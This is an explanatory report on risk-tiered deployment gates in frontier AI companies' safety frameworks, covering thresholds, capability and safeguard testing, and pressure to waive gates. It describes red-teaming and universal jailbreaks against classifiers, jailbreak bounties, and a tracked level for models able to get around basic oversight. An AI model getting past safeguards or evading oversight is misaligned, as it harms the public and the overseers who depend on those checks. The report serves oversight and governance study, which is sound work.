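# Risk-tiered deployment gates for frontier AI models and the pressure to waive them

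## What a deployment gate is

A deployment gate is a rule that an AI model may not reach a given group of users until its developer has met stated conditions. Companies that build the most capable models began writing such rules for themselves in 2023, mainly because they expected that later models could help people make biological weapons or break into important computer systems. The rules cover frontier models, which sixteen developers defined in the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) as general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. The frontier therefore moves each time a better model appears.

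A developer usually sets out its gates in a safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous abilities to the protections they call for. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The core of such a policy is a promise that the company will bring in stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of ability. Anthropic (2026) called this an if-then commitment when it announced the third version of its policy.

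### From a test result to a release decision

A developer runs a gate in seven steps. It describes a danger, sets a threshold, tests the model, adds safeguards, admits a first group of users, monitors what they do, and decides whether to admit the next group. A hypothetical model with a good knowledge of biology can illustrate each step.

A developer first describes how a model could cause serious harm, which it can do before the model exists. Developers call this description a threat model. For example, someone with an undergraduate science degree might use the model as a tutor and end up with a biological weapon. From the threat model, the developer derives a capability threshold, a described level of dangerous ability that triggers stricter safeguards. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 set the threshold for this threat at a model able to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic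 technical backgrounds" to obtain and use such weapons. The wording is quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A model past the threshold falls into a higher risk tier, a band of models that must all meet the same safeguards. OpenAI calls its tiers High and Critical.

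Next the developer tests the model. Suppose it answers written questions about laboratory work as well as a trained biologist does. That result doesn't settle how high the risk is. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low. But passing those tests isn't a strong argument that the risk is high, either. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models come out before such studies end. In doubtful cases the company has acted as though the model had crossed the line, and it switched on its stricter safeguards in May 2025. The developer in the example does the same.

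A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model. In October 2024, Anthropic described four layers of safeguards in a plan preserved in its public log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). Access controls tailor the protections to the type of user. Classifiers, which are smaller automated detectors, scan questions and answers in real time and block the dangerous ones. Slower, more thorough monitoring checks the conversations afterwards. Staff also quickly repair the defences when somebody finds a jailbreak, which is a way of wording requests that gets around them. The safeguards need testing too. Suppose the developer's framework allows general release only if outside testers attack the safeguards for two weeks and fail to extract a full set of dangerous instructions.

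Some users can get access earlier, under different conditions. In a staged release, the developer gives access to successively larger groups and decides before each expansion whether to proceed. The first group might be a few dozen biosecurity laboratories with vetted access, meaning that the developer has checked their identity and purpose. The developer would probably relax some classifiers for them, since their ordinary work consists of questions that a classifier would block. Business customers could come next, followed by a general release to anyone who signs up or pays. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access, frameworks set out what developers must do as capability rises but leave largely open who may then obtain that capability.

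The form of release matters because it changes the risk from one and the same model. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, express this with a multiplier. They estimate the yearly harm that a model would add if the public could use it through the developer's servers, and then write:

harm under a given form of release = *s* × harm under public access

The value of *s* is 1 for public access and lower for restricted access. It can rise above 1 if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone can then copy the model, retrain it and remove its safety layers. These values are the paper's illustrative assumptions, so the formula doesn't establish anything about an actual model, but it shows why the same test result can justify one release and rule out another.

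Once a group of users has access, the developer watches for misuse as far as its monitoring capacity allows, meaning the amount of activity its automated systems and staff can check and act on in time. The developer considers what they find when deciding on access for the next group.

Now suppose that on the ninth day of the attack test somebody extracts most of the instructions, and a competitor is about to launch. The developer could hold the model back, or it could waive the gate, which means letting the release go ahead without meeting one of the gate's conditions. It could do this by announcing an exception, rewriting the framework so that the test no longer counts, or deciding that "most" of the instructions is not a full set. Cutting the test to one week would also have been a waiver, and the developer would never have learned of the problem. Only the announced exception would be obvious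 to an outsider.

Even an honest revision can be hard to tell from a waiver. Anthropic's first policy called for tests every three months, and one round finished three days late, a delay the company said had produced better tests. In its October 2024 revision of the policy, the company disclosed the lapse, judged the risk minimal, and lengthened the interval to six months. The delay was minor, but someone who reads only the new policy cannot know whether the interval changed because three months was a poor choice or because it was inconvenient.

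### How developers came to write gates

OpenAI tried staged release several years before anyone wrote a framework. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest version. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, explains that the company feared people would use the larger versions for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. OpenAI released two larger versions in May and August, and the full 1.5-billion-parameter version in November.

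Between the stages, OpenAI had outside researchers study the model. A Cornell team asked people how credible they found its text. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10 and the previous version 6.72, and OpenAI treated the small difference as a reason to publish. OpenAI had also seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it conceded that it could not know of every threat.

GPT-2's staged release lacked much of what now makes up a gate. Each stage released a larger version of the model, which anyone could then download. In August OpenAI wrote that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the third version, might change its plan for the last one, but it did not specify what finding would be serious enough. By then it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, which limited what withholding the model could achieve. A stage can also end before the developer intends.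 *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes the time between stages as time for monitoring and for research on harms. It gives the example of Stability AI, which lost that time in 2022 when the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, leaked 12 days after the company first offered it as a hosted service.

METR introduced the idea of fixing thresholds in advance, and in September 2023 Anthropic published the first policy built on it. The policy was meant to address risks that did not yet exist. It sorted safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, defined levels 2 and 3, and left level 4 and above largely undefined until Anthropic knew more about what such models could do. Anthropic hoped that competitors would follow, and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

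In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) reported that three of them already had detailed ones. Each company promised to set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below them. The promises were voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds.

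Legal duties came next. California's law has been in effect since 1 January 2026, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, and requires large frontier developers to publish a framework. New York and the European Union have introduced similar requirements.

### Who has a framework, and what is in it

METR's December 2025 count, the newest full one, found twelve companies with a published framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. All twelve had signed the Seoul commitments, which have twenty signatories, including four that joined after the summit. Of the other eight signatories, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six with no framework. The remaining two are IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose document concerned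 AI that runs on its devices.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a narrower but more recent check. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, graded nine leading developers on evidence up to June 2026. Five had published a framework. Z.ai and Mistral had signed at Seoul but had not published one, and DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither signed nor published. Several well-known models therefore reach the public without a published gate.

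METR looked for nine elements in each of the twelve policies. The table shows METR's December result next to the one in the March edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

| Element | March 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 |
| Security for the model's weights | 11 | 11 |
| Safeguards on deployment | 11 | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 |
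| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 |
| Testing that tries to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | 7 |
| Stated timing or frequency of tests | 9 | 9 |
| Internal or external oversight | 10 | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 | 12 |

A full deployment gate needs at least a threshold and a promise to hold a model back when the safeguards are not ready. Eight of the twelve policies have both. Magic's policy has thresholds but no such promise, Naver's has the promise but no thresholds, and Cohere's and Nvidia's have neither.

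METR recorded only whether an element was present. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed how substantial the commitments were, scoring the same twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 51%, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores. They were low partly because the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which make it hard to establish afterwards whether a company kept its word.

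The December count is also becoming outdated. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and METR's *Published company policies* lists it as version 3.4 by November. The Future of Life Institute concluded in July that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. If anything, the two rows on halting now overstate the companies' commitments. Few outsiders have checked compliance, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which still ranks these frameworks as the most detailed voluntary risk management among organisations in the field.

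### Gates on training, on internal use and on release

The rows on halting deployment and halting development refer to different gates, as OpenAI's two tiers show. When a model reaches High, OpenAI promises to put safeguards against misuse in place before deploying it. When a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also promises safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A gate on development makes sense for dangers that exist even without a release, such as theft of the model's weights.

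Between training and release, a company usually uses a model for its own work, which is called internal deployment. Its engineers may write code with a model that no customer has seen, and a gate on release doesn't cover this use. California requires a developer's framework to cover internal deployment too, as Stelling and colleagues note. The Future of Life Institute has urged OpenAI to assess the risks before broad internal use begins.

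From here on, this report focuses on release. Customers start paying for a model at release, so delaying it has an obvious financial cost. Release is also the easiest of these decisions to observe from outside. A launch has a date, a price and people who can log in, whereas a company can pause a training run, or decline to, without anyone else finding out.

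## Setting the risk tiers and thresholds

A release gate depends on a threshold that the developer set before it had the model in question. To set one, the developer names a threat, works out what an attacker would have to do, and identifies the step that currently stops most people who try. The threshold is the level of capability at which a model would remove that obstacle. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) follows much the same procedure. The company traces the main foreseeable routes from a model to severe harm and defines each critical threshold as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to complete a route.

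### From a threat to a threshold

How much a model adds to the risk depends on which obstacle it removes. Suppose someone with a science degree wants to make a biological weapon and, to use invented numbers, has a 50% chance of getting the materials, a 1% chance of doing the laboratory work correctly and a 20% chance of releasing the result effectively. The chance of completing all three steps is 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.1%. A model that made getting the materials certain would raise this only to 0.2%, while one that raised the chance of successful laboratory work to 20% would raise it to 2%. The threshold should therefore be useful help with laboratory work.

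Different attackers face different obstacles, which is one reason to have more than one tier. A person with an undergraduate degree lacks practical skill, while a well-funded team with recent doctorates has the skill but may lack one of the few specialists in the world who could design a new weapon. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has a threshold for each case. In the footnotes, Anthropic describes a team with millions of dollars to spend and estimates that there are hundreds of such specialists.

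A developer also needs a rule for deciding which threats get a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five conditions. There must be a plausible way for a model's ability to lead to the harm, and tests must be able to measure that ability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be new, meaning that nobody could cause it on that scale or at that cost without frontier AI. Finally, it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. A drawback of the testing condition is that a danger nobody knows how to test for gets no threshold, however grave it is.

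The three companies set thresholds for different risks. OpenAI is studying nuclear and radiological weapons but has no threshold for them. Google DeepMind groups them with biological and chemical weapons, and it also has an exploratory threshold for large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattack, so hacking ability alone would not move a model into a higher tier.

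### Why the line measures ability instead of risk

A developer wants to limit risk, meaning the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. In principle it could set a risk threshold, such as no more than 1,000 extra expected deaths a year from any model. Suppose a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 0.1% to 2%. If 50 people a year make a serious attempt and a successful attack kills 10,000, the model adds 50 × 0.019 × 10,000 = 9,500 expected deaths a year and exceeds the threshold. If 5 people a year try and a successful attack kills 1,000, it adds 95 and stays below the threshold. Such attacks have been so rare that nobody can say with confidence which pair of assumptions is closer to the truth.

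The developer can at least test whether the model helps with laboratory work, so it sets the threshold on that ability and uses it as a proxy for risk. OpenAI makes this explicit by asking for tests that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". The proxy becomes unreliable when the other factors change. If the number of would-be attackers doubles, so does the risk, but the test results stay the same.

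Google DeepMind uses a hybrid of capability and risk thresholds. Its critical levels for misuse refer to help that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anyone who applies that wording literally has to estimate misuse attempts and casualties, which capability thresholds were supposed to avoid.

Developers also have to choose a baseline to compare the model with. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for its lower biological threshold. Anthropic's baseline for its higher biological threshold is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. A fixed baseline matters because most new models improve only modestly on the last one. If developers compared each model with its predecessor, a long series of models could make an attack much easier without any one of them crossing the threshold.

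### The thresholds of the three companies

The table gives the current thresholds in condensed form. A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | **Known weapons:** significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, weapons capable of catastrophic damage. **Novel weapons:** replaces the scarce expertise that a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit | **High:** gives novices meaningful help, beyond 2021 tools, in creating known threats. **Critical:** enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle without a human | **Tracked:** helps actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm. **Critical:** helps the same actors enough to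 add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Cyberattack | No threshold | **High:** removes bottlenecks to larger operations, by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. **Critical:** finds and exploits zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems unaided, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a general goal | **Critical:** helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
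| Automated AI research | Replaces all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | **High:** equals a strong mid-career engineer assisting every researcher, compared with 2024. **Critical:** is a superhuman research agent, or delivers a new generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | **Critical, acceleration:** has substantially sped up AI progress compared with historical rates. **Critical, automation:** does the work of any Google team improving AI, at roughly the same cost |

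The lower biological thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI are similar, since both concern people with some scientific training and weapons that already exist. The thresholds for research acceleration differ much more. A threefold speed-up in a company's progress would pass Anthropic's threshold of a doubling but fall short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical tier. Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold applies to a model that has already sped up research, whereas Anthropic also counts a doubling that it only expects.

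A threshold has little effect until the developer attaches a duty to it, and a gate also needs a deadline for that duty. The next table lists the duties and their deadlines. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. The security levels come from RAND, a research institute, and higher levels protect against stronger attackers. Misalignment here means that a model acts against its developer's intentions.

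| Tier | What must be in place | Before which event |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biology | Safeguards against misuse, and security controls | External deployment; security during development |
| OpenAI High, cyber | The same, plus safeguards against misalignment | External deployment; large-scale internal deployment for the misalignment safeguards |
| OpenAI High, research | Security controls | During development |
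| OpenAI Critical, all three | Safeguards and security that the 2025 text leaves unspecified | Any further development |
| Google DeepMind tracked, biology | A review finding that the remaining risk is acceptable | External deployment |
| Google DeepMind critical, biology and cyber | The same review with a safety case; recommended security slightly above level 2 | External deployment |
| Google DeepMind critical, research | The same review with a safety case; recommended security at level 3 or 4 | External deployment and high-risk internal deployment |
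| Anthropic known weapons | Protections at least as strong as its existing level 3 | None named; applies continuously |
| Anthropic novel weapons | Equally strong protections over a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers | None named; applies continuously |
| Anthropic automated research | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, alignment tests, a stronger search for jailbreaks, and externally reviewed risk reports | None named |

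Google DeepMind has one more tracked level, for models that can understand their situation and get around basic oversight. It requires regular risk reviews, which also cover high-risk internal use.

Anthropic's column of events is nearly empty because Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It lists many plans of its own for automated research, but a late one doesn't stop a release. Its remaining firm promises to delay depend on what competitors are doing. Anthropic's policy is therefore the weakest of the three as a gate in the strict sense.

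OpenAI's Critical tier has a clear trigger, but it originally had no standard for safeguards. OpenAI set one in *Path to Astra* (2026), when it judged that a model called Astra had already reached Critical for cyberattack. The standard required safeguards against malicious users and against unauthorised actions by the model itself, both during development and before release. Google DeepMind also expects that it may choose specific safeguards only when a model reaches a threshold.

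Even the security levels in Google DeepMind's rows are less binding than they appear. The framework only recommends the higher security level for misuse in the April update, although the newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes it as a commitment. Google DeepMind can also accept lower security if, for instance, it matches what other developers apply to similar models.

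### Choices in drawing the line

A threshold can be a number or a description of what an attacker could do with the model. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, recently argued for shared thresholds across the industry. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, they would base these partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A shared number would let outsiders compare companies, and nobody could reinterpret it to suit a launch. But perplexity is poorly suited to this. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports. OpenAI also calculates its published values on its own internal code, so nobody else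 can check them. And a model that predicts text better is not necessarily more useful for making a weapon. A description is closer to the danger and outlasts any particular test, but honest experts can disagree about whether a model fits it.

Developers also have to decide how many thresholds to set. Each extra tier needs tests that can distinguish its models from those in the next, and testers already struggle with one threshold. With few tiers, however, a model just below a threshold gets ordinary protections while a nearly identical one just above it gets the full set. Google DeepMind added its tracked levels in April 2026 to address significant risks before they become severe. In March 2025, Anthropic split its research threshold into one for the work of an entry-level researcher and another for dramatic acceleration. Its 2026 policy has a single research threshold again, though Anthropic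 says an earlier threshold that is easier to measure might be sensible.

Setting a warning line below the threshold gives the developer time to react. Suppose a model's test score rises by 5 points a month and the company runs its full tests every three months. The warning line must be at least 15 points below the threshold, or a model could pass both between tests. Google DeepMind calls these warning lines alert thresholds, and may move them or test more often if progress speeds up. It may also reset an alert threshold that a model has reached if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant. Resetting is reasonable when the first setting was too cautious, but it also gives a company in a hurry a way to dismiss a valid warning.

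Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold margin of scale between the model under test and the threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that margin and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. It dropped the figure. A generous margin also subjects users to stricter safeguards while the model is still below the dangerous level.

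Finally, for models above a threshold, a developer can require either a fixed list of controls or an argument that the risk is low. Anthropic started with lists, but in October 2024 it replaced many of the detailed requirements with outcomes to achieve. In 2026 it stopped listing controls for future levels of ability, calling such lists "overly rigid". It now describes the argument a developer should be able to make and which attackers the argument should cover. For known biological weapons, the developer would have to show that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the product or stealing the model's weights.

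A developer making an argument can cite safeguards invented after it wrote its policy, and must consider whether its safeguards work as a whole. A list is easier to check, because an outsider can find out whether a company has classifiers and rewards people for reporting jailbreaks, while judging an argument takes expertise and access to confidential evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good assessment, and would like third parties to judge the arguments eventually.

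OpenAI is moving the same way. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. By November, the company had introduced safety cases and a safety review before a model advances to each new stage, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

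### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic has tested its own design for longer than anyone else, and in February 2026 it reported that preset capability levels were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its main example of what it calls a "zone of ambiguity" is the biology tests, which could show neither low nor high risk. Anthropic switched on the safeguards anyway. But it had also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would help it persuade competitors and governments to act too, and its case is weak if it isn't sure that its own model has crossed one.

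Caution is also easier when a company can afford the next tier's safeguards. Anthropic could introduce its level 3 safeguards at a reasonable cost, so it lost little by treating a model as dangerous when it was unsure. Higher levels might require security that RAND considers "currently not possible". If Anthropic were unsure about a model then, it would have to either stop or find that the model falls below the threshold, and it would have a strong financial incentive to find that it does.

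The threshold for automated research has been harder still to pin down. Earlier in February, Anthropic had admitted that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed the version then in force, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It then reworded the threshold several times:

- **24 February, version 3.0.** The line was AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this might mean doubling the pace of progress or doubling researchers' productivity.
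- **2 April, version 3.1.** Anthropic chose the pace of progress. It presented the change as mainly a clarification, though its changelog acknowledges "some substantive changes".
- **8 July, version 3.4.** Anthropic ruled out the case in which AI speeds up research a great deal but overall progress stays level or slows.

The April choice matters because doubling research effort does not double progress. Doubling the pace of progress means making two normal years of gains in one. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, for a ninefold gain, so two years' progress in one would be a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. To count, progress must be twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Automation must also plausibly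 account for a substantial part of the doubling.

The July change can be illustrated by a case in which progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, but AI tools double it, so the measured pace stays the same. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because a steady pace gives no strong reason to expect the runaway acceleration that the threshold is meant to detect. Anthropic added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

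Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which had access to a private version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR derived a factor of 1.97 from the private report's own figures, but that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold. On the scale of the policy's example, a factor of 1.97 means a 76-fold gain in a year, while a factor of 2 means an 81-fold gain. It's hard to imagine a measurement of AI progress that could reliably separate the two.

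Anthropic announced on 10 November, in an amended prospectus for investors, that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the rule covers a doubling that the company expects. But outsiders can hardly check an expectation, and Zinner notes that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from sharing some material, including forecasts for future models.

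Public figures don't supply the missing information. *Anthropic's Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development in August, up from none in February. That figure measures Claude's share of the work, but the threshold concerns the pace of the results.

Someone comparing the versions might suspect that Anthropic was moving the threshold to keep its models from crossing it. The November announcement counts against this, because the company could have kept arguing that the evidence was unclear. But crossing this threshold did not require Anthropic to stop anything, whereas OpenAI's Critical tier would have required a halt until safeguards were ready. The wording may change again, as UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports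 that Anthropic is considering another update to the policy. Outsiders can't see how close the company's unreleased models were to the threshold at each change.

### Whether a vague threshold can bind

Critics object that a company can always interpret a vague rule in its own favor. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post on the 2025 version, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI generally doesn't say how confident it must be that its safeguards work. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient.

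Anthropic's history supports the reply that precise rules go out of date. Its first policy set a threshold for models able to copy themselves and keep running without human help. By October 2024 Anthropic had concluded that this ability, at the level it had chosen, did not call for stricter safeguards, so it turned the threshold into a checkpoint. A model that reaches the checkpoint gets more testing, and Anthropic prepares stronger safeguards faster, but the stricter standard no longer applies automatically. Anthropic also stopped fixing its tests in advance, because such tests can miss new dangers or raise an alarm too early, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI took a similar view of the 2026 rewrite. It preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep, but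 worried that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached Critical, the top tier of its framework. Eleven days later, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. The measures OpenAI described at the time were stricter than before and included monitoring whenever Astra used tools. Still, outsiders have to trust a company a good deal when it rewrites its rules just as they begin to apply.

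The argument about obsolescence is convincing for tests but much less so for the rest of the rule. A developer can leave its choice of tests open and still specify which event a duty must precede, what baseline to compare against, and what happens when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI's requirement that misuse safeguards come before external deployment is as clear now as it was in 2025. Anthropic's October 2024 policy dealt with unclear evidence in a similarly durable way, by requiring an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold. Without that case, the doubt counted in favour of stricter safeguards. Under the 2026 wording, Anthropic treats the research threshold as met if it determines that a model or the pace of progress has reached it, so the same doubt now leaves the threshold unmet.

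## Testing the model and its safeguards

A gate requires the developer to test whether the model has crossed a threshold and, if it has, whether the safeguards would stop the people the threshold concerns. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of frontier developers, says its members usually work in the same two stages, first assessing the model's capabilities and then the safeguards and the remaining risk.

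Capability tests and safeguard tests use different versions of the same model. To measure capability, testers want the model at its most helpful, so they switch off the classifiers and often use a version that will not refuse. To measure the safeguards, they switch them all on and try to break them. In both tests, a bad result is more conclusive than a good one. If the model writes a working attack, it has the capability, but if it fails, the testers may have prompted it badly. Likewise, if nobody breaks the safeguards, perhaps nobody skilled enough tried for long enough.

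### Measuring what a model can do

The cheapest method is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a score, which lets a developer compare a model with experts and with earlier models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 55.8% on 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, while expert virologists averaged 22.1%. This result doesn't establish that a novice using Astra could carry out the experiments.

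Even a simple score can depend on how testers count refusals. On another biology test, which had 60 questions, OpenAI's warning line was 80%. Astra refused many of the questions, and scored 63% if refusals count as wrong and 90% if they count as right. OpenAI uses the higher figure because a refusal may hide knowledge that a jailbreak could bring out. A company that published only the lower figure could place the same model below the line, and readers would not know that a different count put it above.

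Expert-led assessments better reflect the real danger. Specialists give the model a realistic target, such as an actual web browser, and see what it can do. If the model succeeds, the result is hard to dismiss, but these tests take so much skilled labour that they cover few targets.

Trials with people are the most direct way to measure the capability that a biological threshold describes. In a typical trial, one group of novices works with the model and another with ordinary sources. Researchers compare how far each group gets and attribute the difference to the model. These trials are slow, especially when the work happens in a laboratory. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution and noted that further laboratory trials might change that conclusion.

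### Attacking the safeguards

A developer should first describe the kind of attacker its safeguards have to withstand. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the attacker as a non-expert who needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. One leaked answer would hardly help such a person, but a universal jailbreak would, because it gets detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a field. Anthropic therefore concentrated on making universal jailbreaks rare.

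Red-teaming means attacking a system as an adversary would to find its weaknesses. In a public challenge, Anthropic asked red-teamers to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Four of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question did so on all eight. Anthropic estimated that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and that the average was 50.

This is good evidence that classifiers make attacks take more time and skill, but weaker evidence about the product Anthropic later sold. Anthropic acknowledged that the production classifiers might be less robust because they were smaller and tuned to block fewer innocent requests. An automated comparison on attacks from earlier bounty hunters was more reassuring. The version intended for release blocked 98.3% of them, while an older version that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming blocked 93.1%.

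A bug bounty continues the red-teaming after launch by paying outsiders for the jailbreaks they report. Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000, so someone who needs 50 hours to find a jailbreak could earn up to $520 an hour. Few reports could mean that the safeguards are strong, or that people who find jailbreaks sell them for more elsewhere, so Anthropic also pays firms to watch black markets.

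No developer expects its safeguards to hold every time. Anthropic predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would generally be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or 36 to 73 days a year. Scattered days would be of little use to an attacker who needs weeks of continuous help, but a single stretch of five weeks would also fit the prediction and might be long enough. The argument therefore depends on fast repair. Anthropic can often adjust a classifier within 1 to 10 days, but it expects fundamental flaws to take weeks or months to fix.

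The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, according to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the time its red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models. A safeguard test measures how much time and skill an attack takes, and the developer has to decide how much is enough.

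### Astra, from suspicion to release

OpenAI's Astra went through both tests in public within a month. A model must meet one of two conditions to reach the Critical threshold for cyberattack: it can exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without help, or it can carry out novel attacks when given a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level. Without waiting for a firmer answer, it paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and expanded its tests of the safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that no frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk before. OpenAI had voluntarily told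 the White House about the delay. The government was still working out how to review models before release.

Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench was OpenAI's most striking result but one of its least reliable. ExploitBench is a public benchmark in which a model must turn 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. OpenAI found that in one task Astra had failed with the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling a different published one, so the score partly measured memory. The company then built a new benchmark from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also discovered and used two previously unknown flaws.

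OpenAI's specialists also had Astra attack a browser and an operating system in a laboratory. They supervised for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The specialists then realised that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the public version. It also found a way to take over the operating system within 12 hours.

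Irregular, an outside security company, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. It is also unclear whether one browser and one operating system count as "many" systems. OpenAI could have used these points to argue that Astra fell short of the threshold. Instead it designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, which counts in favour of how it ran this part of the gate.

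The second half of the process was harder for outsiders to follow. In its 1 September announcement, OpenAI also declared Astra's safeguards sufficient, although a new round of red-teaming was still under way. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, and published the system card the same day. Outsiders who had not taken part in the testing therefore could not examine most of the evidence before the release.

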